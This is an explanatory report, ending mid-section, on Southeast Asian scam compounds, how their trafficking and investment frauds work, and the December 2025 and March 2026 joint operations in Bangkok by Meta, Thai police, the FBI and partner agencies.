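# The March 2026 operation by Meta and police agencies against Southeast Asian scam centres

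## How scam centres in Southeast Asia work

On 11 March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it had disabled more than 150,000 accounts in a joint operation with police against scam centres in Southeast Asia. It also said that Thai police had arrested 21 people. According to AFP's *Global crackdown targets Southeast Asia's criminal scam networks* (2026), the Royal Thai Police led the operation alongside the FBI and the US Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force, and agencies from nine other countries took part. Many of the targeted networks operate from Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos.

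A scam centre, or scam compound, is a guarded site where many workers, some of them trafficking victims held by force, defraud people online. Recruiters lure these victims to the site with false job offers, and the operators then force them to defraud other people, who generally live abroad. INTERPOL calls this a "dual-victim model" in its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026).

### Inside a compound

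*Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes the buildings in detail, drawing on visits to active and abandoned sites and interviews with former workers. Walls topped with barbed wire surround some compounds, and armed guards and dogs watch the gate. The cameras point inwards because security is mainly meant to keep workers in. Offices hold rows of computers and phones. Workers sleep in bunk beds in dormitory blocks, while managers live in suites on the top floors or in flats nearby. Rooms with blacked-out windows are used for punishment. Karaoke bars, restaurants and clinics on the site take back part of the workers' earnings, and a single painkiller can cost $50.

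Scam centres vary widely in size. Survivors interviewed for the UN human rights office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) described self-contained towns, some of more than 500 acres. Other operations fill one apartment or a few hotel floors. Observers told Amerhauser and Thill that scam groups in the Philippines split into small units in nondescript buildings after the government banned licensed offshore gambling companies at the end of 2024.

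Several scam operations commonly share one compound. Chinese-speaking criminal networks run many of them, and most of the Japanese and South Korean groups that Amerhauser and Thill describe appear to rent their space from powerful local developers. The tenants can also buy much of what they need. Delphine Schantz, who heads the regional office of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), said that the groups' model "looks like corporate franchising", with the same networks offering money laundering, people trafficking and data harvesting as services (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). Arresting one group therefore leaves the building, guards and suppliers in place.

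### Why the centres grew up in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos

The scam centres grew out of casinos. China bans gambling, so from the 1990s operators built casinos for Chinese customers in neighbouring countries that regulated them loosely. Online casinos followed, with large marketing teams who found gamblers on social media and talked them into moving money abroad. During the COVID-19 pandemic, China closed its borders and ordered its travellers home, and the casinos lost their guests and much of their staff at once, according to the United States Institute of Peace report *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024). The operators still had the buildings and long experience persuading strangers online. They turned to fraud, widened their targets from China to the whole world, and paid trafficking networks to find new workers.

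In Cambodia the conversion began in late 2020, in the casino districts of Sihanoukville, Poipet, Bavet and the capital, Phnom Penh. Members of the local elite own many of the compounds there.

Armed groups played a larger part in Myanmar's centres. In 2006 the army offered to let ethnic militias run their own zones, and any illicit business in them, if they came under its command as "border guard forces". From 2017 gambling cities went up on the Thai border, on land that one of these forces controlled. The elected government moved to close them in 2020, and Thailand cut off electricity and internet to the largest, Shwe Kokko. The military coup of February 2021 reversed these measures, and Shwe Kokko immediately came back online. By mid-2023 the United States Institute of Peace counted more than 30 scam enclaves along Myanmar's Thai border and nearly 100 along its Chinese border. China acted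 against the northern enclaves late that year, and many operators then moved south to the Thai border, or to Cambodia and Laos.

Scam centres in Laos usually operate in special economic zones, where the government relaxes taxes and rules to attract investors. The best known is businessman Zhao Wei's Golden Triangle zone. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that deregulation made the zones an ideal base for criminal networks. Amerhauser and Thill see no causal link, because investigators have confirmed scam operations in only a limited number of legally designated zones, and many of the "zones" in news reports are self-declared. The spread of centres into ordinary cities in Cambodia and Myanmar supports their view, since operators protected by the police or the army have little need of special legal status.

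The evidence that officials protect the centres is mostly testimony, but it is consistent. Survivors told OHCHR that they saw police enter compounds and take payments from managers, and that operators hid workers or moved them elsewhere before raids. UNODC, which OHCHR quotes, concluded that large-scale centres "could not exist without some official complicity". The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) also points to weaker policing where the centres cluster and lax regulation of cryptocurrency, which lets the proceeds leave the country without passing through a bank.

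### How workers arrive and why they stay

Most recruits hear of the job from somebody they trust. Of the 19 survivors OHCHR interviewed, seven had a recruiter whom they knew personally and trusted, and another seven first heard of the offer from such a person. This is a very small sample, but a separate study of 62 survivors found that 79 percent had come to the job through acquaintances. The offers were for ordinary work in sales, restaurants, translation or programming, and some came with several rounds of interviews and typing tests. Recruiters used Facebook more than any other platform, so Meta's services are used to recruit scammers as well as to run the scams.

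The syndicates often bring recruits to Thailand first, then take their identity documents and move them to the compounds, according to *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026), a US Justice Department statement published by the IRS. Many recruits first see a contract at the compound. One Bangladeshi survivor had to sign for 18 months and promise the company $200,000 in profit. Working days of more than 16 hours are common, and managers fine workers for trivial offences, so debts grow faster than wages. Those who miss their targets face beatings, electric shocks or sale to another compound. Survivors told OHCHR of exit "bills" of $3,000 to $4,500 and of far higher ransom demands to families. Some managers offer release to anyone who recruits replacements, which helps explain why friends and relatives so often act as recruiters.

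Some workers knew that the job was fraud but discovered only inside that they could not leave, while others arrived as trafficking victims and stayed because they were making money. Workers in the first group can still count as trafficking victims, because under the UN protocol on trafficking a person's consent to being exploited is irrelevant once a recruiter has used force, deception or abuse of power. Police and Meta can tell little from a fraudulent account about whether the person running it is a criminal, a captive or something in between.

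### One investment fraud from first message to laundered money

Dennis, an 82-year-old man in Virginia, met a woman called "Jessie" on Facebook. They chatted for months and grew close. She told him she earned money by investing in cryptocurrency, and gradually persuaded him to invest his savings too. Then Jessie and the money disappeared. Dennis killed himself in March 2024. *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), a staff report from the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, opens with his case.

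In a typical cryptocurrency investment fraud, a scammer befriends a victim over weeks or months and leads them to pay into a fake investment platform. Scammers call this "pig butchering", after the fattening of a pig before slaughter; INTERPOL prefers "romance baiting". Each stage depends on legitimate companies' services and gives somebody a chance to intervene.

Scam centre workers first contact people through a social media or dating profile, or by text message. The first message often appears to be meant for someone else. Workers send these messages in great numbers and pursue the few people who reply. The platform can disable the account at this stage, and a phone company can block the texts. However, losing an account this early does the scammer little harm, because no victim is tied to it yet.

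Scammers court victims over private messages and sometimes video calls, so they need a messaging account that lasts. If the company running the service disables the account at this stage, the scammer may lose months of work, unless they have already moved the victim to a second app. On services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, the company cannot read the messages and has to judge an account by its behaviour and users' complaints.

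The first payment usually begins at the victim's own bank. The scammer encourages the victim to wire money to a genuine cryptocurrency exchange and buy a stablecoin, a digital coin whose value follows the US dollar. The victim has lost nothing at this stage, because the coins are in an account that the victim controls. Both the bank and the exchange can delay the payment, ask what it is for or give a warning, but a victim who trusts the scammer more than the bank may ignore them.

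**The fake platform** is a website or app where the victim opens an account and sees large, invented profits. Scammers often pay back a little money early on to make it convincing. Each deposit goes to a crypto wallet, the digital equivalent of an account, that the syndicate controls, and the victim cannot reverse the transfer. The site needs a domain name and a hosting company, and an app may need an app store. US companies host many of these sites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud* (November 2025), so the sites are within reach of American courts. By then the Strike Force had seized websites used by scammers at Tai Chang, a compound in Myanmar. Victims keep depositing until they run out of money or grow suspicious. The scammers then cut contact, and often a new stranger appears, posing as a lawyer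 or police officer who can recover the loss for a fee.

**The laundering** starts on the blockchain, the public ledger that records every transfer. Investigators can follow the coins from wallet to wallet, but they cannot see who owns a wallet. They get a name only when the money reaches an exchange that has to check its customers' identity, and that name may belong to a "money mule", someone who lends or sells an identity or a bank account. Trafficked workers told OHCHR that syndicates had made them open bank accounts for this purpose. Brokers finally swap the coins for ordinary money, which re-enters the banks. Exchanges can freeze coins on their own books if they are warned in time, and banks can close mule accounts, but many exchanges have chosen to operate in countries where US investigators cannot compel them to help. One provider in the Mekong region handled between $49 billion and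 $64 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021 to 2024, according to *Cyber-Fraud, Underground Banking, and Technological Innovation Fuels Crime in SE Asia*, a summary of UNODC research by the anti-scam alliance GASA.

All of these stages need an internet connection at the compound. Cutting it stops every worker in the building at once, which removing accounts cannot do. Thailand tried this in 2025 by cutting electricity, internet and fuel supplies to compounds across the Myanmar border. The syndicates allegedly switched to Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, and searchers found dozens of its terminals in compounds around the border town of Myawaddy. Cutting the connection then depended on SpaceX, which can shut off terminals, and on US prosecutors, who sought warrants to seize some.

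No single company sees the whole sequence. Meta may see the first message but never the wallet, and the exchange where the customer buys coins knows nothing about Jessie. This is the practical reason for bringing the companies together with the police. The Strike Force did so in Washington in May 2026, and the participants it named included Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, the exchange Coinbase, the blockchain analysts TRM Labs, SpaceX and the network company Zenlayer. The list in the IRS statement does not include a bank.

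### Digital arrest, romance and job scams

In a digital arrest scam, callers pose as police, often on video, and press the victim to pay an invented fine. It is a form of what INTERPOL calls impersonation fraud, which relies on the victim's fear of an authority they could plausibly have dealings with. The scammer does not need an investment platform or a long friendship with the victim, so there are fewer services to cut off and less time to do it.

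In romance fraud, the scammer courts the victim and then, instead of proposing an investment, asks for money for an emergency such as a medical bill or a travel mishap. In a job scam, the victim pays a fee to register for work that does not exist, which INTERPOL classes as advance-payment fraud. The false job offers used to staff the compounds are a different crime, since their purpose is to obtain workers.

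These schemes look different to victims, but Amerhauser and Thill found that they often come from the same types of compound. Trafficked workers have also reported being told to turn to sexual blackmail when an investment scam fails. A centre that loses one method can therefore try another with the same staff and phones.

### How many workers, and how much money

In February 2026, OHCHR said that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries worked in the scam centres, and called the estimates behind this figure credible. The UNOG Newsroom reported in 2023 that the same office had cited sources indicating that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under coercion. In 2024, the United States Institute of Peace added its own estimate of 85,000 for Laos and arrived at roughly 300,000 for the Mekong region. OHCHR's 2026 report cites the institute, along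 with statements in which INTERPOL and UN experts say only "hundreds of thousands". The 300,000 figure is therefore about three years old and is not based on a count.

The range of nationalities is more certain because it is based on identified victims. INTERPOL counted 66 nationalities in early 2025 and nearly 80 by the end of that year.

The usual figure for worldwide takings is $64 billion a year. It comes from a United States Institute of Peace study, which multiplied 500,000 scammers by $350 a day each for 365 days to get $63.9 billion for 2023. The institute took the method from a UNODC estimate for Cambodia. Both the number of scammers and their daily takings are guesses. If the average worker brought in half as much, the total would be $32 billion. The Bangladeshi worker's testimony gives slight support to the $350 assumption, since his contract for $200,000 in 18 months comes to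 about $365 a day. However, that was what his managers demanded and may be far from what workers achieve.

The study is also inconsistent. Its text gives $43.8 billion for the Mekong countries, but its rows for Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos add up to $39 billion, the total reported in USAGM's *Southeast Asia scam centers swindle billions*. At $350 a day per worker, the higher figure would require some 343,000 workers, but the three rows add up to 305,000. OHCHR nevertheless repeated the $43.8 billion in 2026 as an "authoritative estimate". OHCHR also describes the worldwide figure as profits, while UN News (2026) describes it as revenues. The Stimson Center attributes all of it to syndicates in Southeast Asia, and the Justice Department was still citing it in June 2026. These sources all repeat one calculation, so they do not confirm it.

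UNODC estimated in July 2026 that scams caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. According to Koroleva, the range covers losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. It therefore excludes American and European victims, and it may include fraud unconnected to scam centres. Fortune (2026) instead presented the range as losses caused by groups based in Southeast Asia. UNODC (2024) had estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023 in East and Southeast Asia alone. Adding Australia and New Zealand probably explains little of the increase, since Australians reported only about $1.1 billion in romance and investment losses in 2023. The rest could reflect real growth, a broader method of estimation, or both.

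The highest total, INTERPOL's $442 billion for 2025, comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and covers financial fraud of every kind worldwide. The lowest comes from the analysis firm Chainalysis, which traced at least $9.9 billion in cryptocurrency to scams in 2024. That figure does not include payments in ordinary money or payments to wallets not yet linked to a scam. Governments in the region reject the large estimates. Cambodia's interior ministry called such claims an "attempt to exaggerate the reality", but Amerhauser and Thill found that none of these governments had offered comprehensive figures of its own.

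## From separate takedowns to the first joint operation in December 2025

Until late 2025, Meta and the police mostly acted against scam centres separately. Meta removed accounts, police forces made arrests, and the two sides shared information case by case.

Meta's investigators began this work in about 2022 with compounds in Cambodia, then followed the syndicates as new centres appeared in Laos, Myanmar and the United Arab Emirates. Meta first described its approach publicly in *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024), which quotes the Bangkok police commander Teeradej Thumsutee as saying that the Royal Thai Police had already been working with Meta against scam centres for more than two years. The joint operations in Bangkok grew out of that relationship.

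### The accounts Meta had already removed

Meta has published several totals for scam-centre accounts. They are easy to confuse, because they cover different periods and different apps.

In November 2024 Meta reported that it had taken down over two million accounts so far that year. It linked them to centres in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos, the United Arab Emirates and the Philippines, but did not break the total down by app. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) gives a much larger number for the first half of 2025, nearly 12 million accounts across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

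WhatsApp accounts probably made up more than half of those 12 million. WhatsApp removed 6.8 million accounts in the same six months, according to the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*. The BBC said "many" belonged to scam centres in Southeast Asia, while Dawn reported that WhatsApp had linked them all to scam centres, most of them in that region. If all 6.8 million are included in the 12 million, Facebook and Instagram account for the other five million or so.

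Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a total of 10.9 million accounts removed in 2025, along with 600,000 Facebook Pages and 112,000 advertising accounts. The account total is lower than the one for the first half of the year, but it covers only Facebook and Instagram and leaves out the millions of accounts that WhatsApp removed.

All of these numbers come from Meta, and they measure its enforcement better than they measure fraud. A rise from two million to 12 million could mean that the syndicates were opening more accounts, that Meta was finding more of them, or that it had begun to count WhatsApp. Meta also disables most scam-centre accounts before they have contacted anyone, so it often cannot tell what kind of scam the operator planned or who the target was. WhatsApp's external affairs director, Clair Deevy, said her team had disabled the 6.8 million accounts before the criminals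 could use them. Such accounts are easy to replace, so one worker whose accounts keep being disabled may add dozens to the total.

### From one account to a network

If Meta removes a single account, the person running it can carry on with their other accounts. Meta's investigators therefore try to map the whole network and remove it all at once, a method the company calls "Network Disruption" on its *Security* page.

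Meta's investigators need a lead to start from, which may come from a user's complaint, a police force or another company. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, noticed people using its tools to write and translate scam messages and told Meta. The investigators traced the activity to what appeared to be a newly opened compound in Cambodia, whose workers were writing to people in Japanese and Chinese.

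The investigators then look for other accounts that share features with the known one. Meta describes its evidence only as "technical and behavioral signals". On social media generally, technical signals include the device, the internet address, and the phone number or email address behind an account. Behavioural signals include identical opening messages, reused photographs, and groups of accounts that become active at the same hours. A single match is weak evidence, since many unconnected customers of a mobile operator can share an internet address, but several matches are much harder to explain by chance. Each new account may lead to more, and the investigators stop when the links become too weak to trust.

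After the removal, Meta adds the network's signals to its automated systems, which scan for the same operators trying to return. It also designates some of the syndicates as dangerous organisations and bans them from its services. Most scam-centre accounts start with "lifestyle" pictures of food, travel and fashion, which break no rules, but the ban lets Meta remove such an account because a banned syndicate runs it.

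One network that Meta traced this way had more than 6,400 Facebook accounts and Pages, which Meta removed between January and October 2025. The operators, based in Cambodia, posed as police and officials from six countries, including the United States, Australia and Thailand. They searched Facebook groups for people who had already lost money to a scam and offered to recover it for a fee. Meta found the accounts through its own investigations, government reports and user complaints, then matched them with compounds it already knew about.

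Scammers imitate ordinary users, and Meta acknowledges that a platform may not be confident enough to act without clear signs of bad intent. Meta also rarely sees the payments, so it set up the Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE) with banks. By December 2025 more than 50 financial institutions were sharing information through FIRE, and their tips had led to the removal of tens of thousands of accounts, profiles and Pages, according to Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025).

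Police have victims' statements, seized phones and the power to arrest, none of which Meta or a bank can obtain. Before the Bangkok meetings, however, information could reach police indirectly. In October 2025 Singapore's police arrested seven men over a gambling site that kept demanding payments before it would release any winnings. Victims had lost more than $175,000. Meta had shared part of the evidence through the FBI.

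### The Scam Center Strike Force

On 12 November 2025 Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, announced the Scam Center Strike Force, a unit devoted to scam centres in Southeast Asia. It joins her office with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which contributed its sections for computer crime, fraud and money laundering. The US Attorney's office in Rhode Island also helps, and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments are partners.

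The unit uses powers its members already held. Prosecutors can charge people abroad and ask courts for warrants to seize websites, equipment and cryptocurrency. The Treasury can freeze a group's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. On the day the unit launched, the Treasury imposed these sanctions on the armed group that protects the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar. A single unit lets one investigation support all of these measures. One of the unit's teams works on Myanmar, another on the wider region and a third on seizing cryptocurrency.

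By the day it was announced, the Strike Force had already seized and forfeited $401.7 million in cryptocurrency and was starting forfeiture proceedings for another $80 million, so some of the work must have started earlier. Seizure gives the government control of the coins, but it must also become their legal owner, through forfeiture, before it can return them to victims. The U.S. Department of Justice put American losses to the scam industry at nearly $10 billion a year, so the $401.7 million equals about two weeks of losses. The department did not answer when a reporter asked how it would repay victims or decide who was owed what, according to The Record's *US announces 'strike force' to counter Southeast Asian cyber scams*.

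The regional team had also investigated a group of scam centres on Bali, where workers took orders from organisers in Cambodia and targeted more than 150 people in the United States. Information from the team helped Indonesian authorities prosecute 38 Indonesians. In Thailand, FBI agents had joined a police "war room" in Bangkok that worked on compounds across the border, including KK Park, which Myanmar's army had raided the month before. The agents gave the Strike Force a permanent presence in the city where the joint operations would take place.

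Pirro also called on American companies to cut off scammers, who were reaching their victims through American social networks, phone services and web hosts. The Strike Force said it would seize and disable such infrastructure itself, including social media accounts, but a company can close accounts under its own rules without waiting for a warrant. Meta had its own reasons to be seen cooperating, since Reuters had published internal documents about the company's income from scam advertising less than a week earlier.

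### The Tai Chang case

Tai Chang, also known as Casino Kosai, is a compound in the village of Kyaukhat, near the Thai border. At its launch, the Strike Force announced that it had seized two web domains that scammers there had used. It seized a third less than three weeks later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Announces Seizure of Fake Cryptocurrency Investment Domain*.

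The third site posed as an investment platform called Tickmilleas. Scammers walked victims through supposed trades. The site showed the usual invented profits. It also showed deposits that the scammers claimed to have made into the victims' accounts, which made the scheme look like a shared venture. The site sent visitors to Google's and Apple's app stores to download matching apps.

The scammers had registered the domain in early November, and by the start of December the FBI had identified several people who had lost money through it. The timing suggests that the first two seizures had not stopped the scammers, who either were replacing the sites they had just lost or had been running several at once.

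The Strike Force filed an affidavit in support of seizing the domain, and visitors to the site would then see a warning instead of the fake platform. It told Google and Apple about the apps, and the companies removed several of them. It also worked with Meta to identify accounts run from the compound, and Meta removed about 2,000. Meta said these were Facebook accounts targeting people in the United States and elsewhere, and that it had acted on information shared with it.

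Two thousand accounts is very few compared with the millions that Meta was removing every year. But these accounts came from a known compound, and the scammers lost them at about the same time as the website and the apps were targeted. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department has reported how quickly the scammers replaced the tools they lost.

### The Bangkok pilot, 8–12 December 2025

The following week, investigators from Meta and several police forces met in Bangkok for the first Joint Disruption Week, a multi-day meeting where police and companies share information on scam networks and act on it. The Royal Thai Police's Anti Cyber Scam Centre (ACSC) hosted the meeting. English-language reports translate the centre's name in several ways.

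The Nation's *ASCS hits scam networks in Joint Disruption Week crackdown* (2025) gives the fullest list of participants. The United States sent the Strike Force, the FBI, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations. The Australian Federal Police, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Singapore Police Force also attended. Meta's later account (2026) named only the Thai and American agencies and referred to the rest as "other law enforcement agencies". It presented Britain, Australia and Singapore as part of the "broader coalition" of March 2026, although The Nation lists agencies from all three countries at the first operation in December 2025.

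Meta was the only company on the list, so the pilot included people who could see the accounts and others who could make arrests, but no bank or cryptocurrency exchange that could stop a payment.

#### What "live information sharing" meant

Meta described the week as "intensive live information sharing" but did not explain the procedure. Normally, a police force sends the company a written request about a particular account and waits for an answer. If the police and the company are in different countries, the request may have to go through both governments. The scammer may have dropped the account by the time the answer arrives.

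With everyone in one place, a police officer could give a Meta investigator a phone number or profile from a victim's complaint. The investigator could immediately look for connected accounts and disable them, and any new detail could help another force with its own case. This is a reconstruction, but it fits what the participants reported about the second week, in March 2026. Meta said then that it had disabled accounts using information from police, and that the partners had connected separate pieces of information. Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) adds that Meta shared platform data about suspicious activity, so information went both ways in March. It is unclear whether the police saw users' messages or only details about their accounts.

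#### The 59,000 removals

Meta reported that the pilot led to the removal of 59,000 accounts, Pages and Groups. The Nation called them all "pages" in one place and referred to pages and Facebook accounts in another. The mixed description is more plausible. Thai police, who meet Meta every month outside the joint operations, recorded some 52,000 blocked Facebook pages from October 2025 to February 2026, according to Toute la Thaïlande's *Thailand and Meta are cracking down on online scam networks*. If that tally includes the December operation, the 59,000 cannot all have been pages.

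The Thai police linked the removed material to money laundering and illegal recruitment. At Tai Chang, by contrast, Meta had removed accounts that were targeting victims. Removing recruitment or laundering pages could hamper a syndicate without interrupting its contact with victims. Neither Meta nor the police have published a breakdown, so the share of each kind is unknown.

Police Lieutenant General Jirabhop Bhuridej, one of the officers in charge, called the results a record. For Meta, the pilot's 59,000 removals were modest, equal to about two days of its usual work. The company removed 10.9 million scam-centre accounts from Facebook and Instagram in 2025, or about 30,000 a day. The comparison slightly understates the pilot's importance, because most of the accounts in the yearly figure had never contacted anyone, while accounts the police already knew about were more likely to be in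 use. However, Meta's automated systems might have caught many of the 59,000 anyway.

#### The 4,000 advertisements a day

The Nation also reported that, thanks to improved detection, the partners were now blocking more than 4,000 scam advertisements a day. The mid-December Vietnam News Agency report *Thailand removes over 59,000 scam-linked accounts* (VietnamPlus) gives a range of 4,000 to 5,000 and attributes it to Jirabhop. Meta did not mention the figure in its account of the pilot.

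Nobody can tell how much of this was new without a number for the weeks before. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only advertisements shown in Thailand. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements worldwide in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That is about 436,000 a day, so the Thai figure would be around 1 percent of the total. It could still be a real improvement for one country, but the claim relies on the Thai police's account.

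#### Six suspects or six arrest warrants

In December, the Thai police said they had identified six suspects. The Nation reported that they included labour brokers connected to large scam centres in Cambodia, and that legal proceedings were beginning. VietnamPlus reported that the six were suspected organisers and recruiters for gangs in Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border, and that the police planned to arrest them once they crossed into Thailand. At the start of 2025, Poipet and other parts of northern Cambodia had produced more scams on Meta's platforms than anywhere else in the region.

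Three months later, Meta said the pilot had resulted in six arrest warrants. The ACSC gave the same number in a statement quoted in *Meta shuts over 150k scam profiles*, a Bangkok Post report (Ngamkham, 2026). The statement closely follows the wording of Meta's announcement, so it is weak independent confirmation, but it does show that the police endorsed the claim.

The two versions are compatible, because police identify a suspect before they seek a warrant and the December reports appeared within days of the operation. Most likely, the warrants concern the same six people and a court issued them during the operation or in the weeks after it. None of these accounts names the suspects, gives the charges or reports that the police had caught any of them. Thailand and Cambodia had fought over their border that year, so the Thai police could hardly count on Cambodian officers to make the arrests.

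The ACSC nevertheless treated the pilot as a model to build on. It planned to work with more foreign police forces in 2026 and to invite other large technology companies to join Meta.

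## The Bangkok operation of March 2026

Investigators returned to Bangkok for the second Joint Disruption Week in the week beginning 2 March 2026. The ACSC hosted the operation, as it had the December pilot, and led it jointly with the FBI and the Scam Center Strike Force. Police from nine other countries took part. Staff from LINE, a messaging app with many users in Thailand and Japan, joined Meta's investigators.

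Meta announced the results on Wednesday 11 March and placed the operation in the previous week. The Singapore news site Mothership's *SPF partners with Meta & global law enforcement to take down 150,000* (2026) gives the week of 2 March. Ngamkham, citing an ACSC statement, reported that the week "officially concluded" on 12 March, and The Nation's *FBI and Meta Join Forces with Thai Police to Dismantle Transnational Scam* (2026) gives the same date. The investigators had probably finished by the 11th, since the totals in the Thai reports match those Meta had already published. The later date may be when a closing event was held or when the ACSC issued its statement.

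### Who took part

| Country or company | Participant | Known part in the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Royal Thai Police, through the ACSC | Hosted and jointly led the week; made all 21 arrests |
| United States | FBI and Scam Center Strike Force | Jointly led the week |
| United Kingdom | National Crime Agency | Took part |
| Australia | Australian Federal Police | Took part |
| Singapore | Singapore Police Force | Took part |
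| Indonesia | Indonesian National Police | Took part |
| Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea | Agencies not named | Took part |
| Meta | Company investigators | Disabled the accounts; gave police data from its platforms |
| LINE | Company representatives | Joined the discussions |

The third column has little detail because the participants described their work collectively. Meta credited "law enforcement partners" with the information that led to the removals but did not say which force supplied what. A single agency could have provided most of the leads while others mainly watched.

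Reports give the number of countries as either ten or eleven. Meta's announcement names eleven, including Thailand and the United States, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the same number in *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026). The ACSC and a government spokeswoman, Lalida Pertwivatana, both referred to agencies from ten countries. Her statement of 14 March appears in Thairath Online's *Thailand Joins International Effort to Crack Down on Transnational Scam Networks* (2026). Ten is the correct number of foreign partners, excluding Thailand as the host.

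The Nation called this a "10-nation operation", and CPO Magazine's *Meta and Law Enforcement Take Down 150,000 Scam Accounts* counted the Thai police among the ten. Both probably mistook the number of foreign partners for the total number of countries. The list in AdNews' *Meta and Federal Police in scam crackdown* (2026) also has ten countries, but only because it omits the Philippines. Meta's own list begins with "including", so another country may have attended, though none of these reports names one.

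Mothership also reported that Singapore's police were first invited in March, but The Nation's more specific list, published at the time of the December pilot, already included them.

None of the published lists includes Cambodia, Myanmar or Laos, so as far as is publicly known, nobody at the meeting had the power to arrest people inside most of the compounds. India is also absent from the lists, although Meta's investigations had found that users there were among the scam syndicates' most frequent targets.

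#### What the agencies said

Meta's announcement carried statements from five police officers. None of them described a case from the week.

Police Lieutenant General Jirabhop Bhuridej, who had also spoken for the Thai police after the pilot, said that online scams "are not a faceless crime" and that the police would keep suppressing them. Nick Sharp, the National Crime Agency's deputy director for fraud, called Southeast Asia "a particular hotspot" for criminals who target people in Britain. Gregory Kang, of the Singapore police's cybercrime division, argued that police and companies disrupt networks more effectively when they share information proactively. Kristie Cressy, the Australian Federal Police's senior officer in Bangkok, attributed the week's success to partnerships between agencies with a common goal.

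In the Indonesian statement, Brigadier General Roberto Pasaribu, the head of cybercrime investigation for the Jakarta regional police, thanked the organisers for "valuable insights" and said the week had improved the participants' collective capacity. His description sounds more like a training visit than an operation, and for some of the newer partners the week may have been mostly training. Meta said that one purpose of the week was to "deepen partnerships" and improve shared systems.

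The announcement quoted no American official, although US agencies helped to lead the operation and the White House issued an executive order on scams on 6 March, the same week. Chris Sonderby, Meta's deputy general counsel, said the operation showed that cooperation could disrupt crime "at its source". That claim fits the arrests better than the account removals, because a worker who loses a Facebook account is still in the compound with the same manager and phone.

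#### LINE's part

The three sources describe different levels of involvement by LINE. Meta wrote only that LINE's representatives came "to participate in discussions". The Nation reported that LINE had joined to help develop regional prevention strategies. The Thai government described the most involvement, citing cooperation with technology companies such as LINE in "data sharing and investigative support".

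Meta's version is the safest to rely on, because Meta was present and claimed the least. The Thai government's version may describe LINE's wider cooperation with the police, or what LINE was expected to do later. No source on the week's events reports that LINE closed any accounts.

LINE's presence could still matter because Meta can no longer follow a conversation once scammers move it from Facebook to LINE, which is when the scam becomes serious. If the two companies compare phone numbers or profile pictures, they can link the two parts of the conversation. Neither company has disclosed whether they did this in March.

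### How a lead became a disabled account

Meta has not published a worked example from the week, but its statements and usual method suggest how a case might have gone. Suppose a woman in Osaka reports to police a Facebook profile that was used to talk her into a fake investment, and police in Toronto have a phone number from a similar complaint. Neither force has any reason to connect the two cases. In Bangkok, their officers give both details to a Meta investigator, who finds that the same device was used to log in to the reported profile and to an account registered with the Toronto number. The investigator then traces the rest of the network and disables it.

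The police would gain something as well, since the two forces now know that they are investigating the same network.

Meta decides whether to disable an account, and a police tip only gives the company a reason to look. In a statement published by the IRS, the Justice Department described similar steps that companies took at a later meeting, in Washington in May, as "voluntary action". Meta's investigators have to be satisfied that an account breaks the company's rules, but do not have to identify the person using it. This is one reason they can disable thousands of accounts in the time police need to build a single case.

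Disabling an account also warns whoever runs it. Police who are close to an arrest may want Meta to wait until they have seized the suspect's phone, while Meta may want to act before another victim pays. People in the same room can settle this in a few minutes. None of the participants has revealed whether such conflicts arose or, if so, how they handled them.

### Which way the information flowed

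Meta and the police exchanged information during the week. Axios reported that Meta shared platform data, but in its own announcement Meta emphasised the intelligence it received from police. According to AFP, Meta's investigators received that intelligence in real time.

Police information led to disabled accounts. VOI's *Disable 10 Million Fraud Accounts by 2025, Meta Strengthens Partnership*, which carries a version of Meta's statement released in Indonesia, says that information from Meta also contributed to the 21 arrests. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) similarly credits the company with "sharing intelligence that contributed to" the arrests made in the third joint operation.

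Meta had some reason to stress the police's contribution in its main announcement. Shutting accounts on a police tip makes a company look cooperative, but handing over its users' data invites questions about privacy. Meta has not specified what it gave the police in March, under what legal authority, or about how many people.

### How a lead became an arrest

The police have a harder task than Meta, because they must connect an account to a person. The profile's name and photograph are probably false, but the phone number behind the account may be real. Officers could trace a Thai number through the mobile operator to a subscriber. They would still need evidence that the subscriber had committed an offence, and had not just lent or sold someone a SIM card.

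This usually takes longer than a week. Meta announced the arrests only nine days after the operation's week began, so the Thai police had probably been investigating many of the suspects already. In that case, Meta may have supplied a link the police were missing or confirmed what they suspected. The phrase in VOI's report, "contributed to", could describe either, or very little help. Without the case files, nobody outside the operation can tell how many of the 21 the police would have arrested anyway.

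### The 150,000 accounts

Meta disabled "over 150,000 accounts involved in or supporting scam center networks". It did not define "involved in" or "supporting", but TechChannel News' *Meta and global police dismantle Southeast Asia scam networks* interprets the first as accounts used directly in scams and the second as profiles that supported the infrastructure behind the scams.

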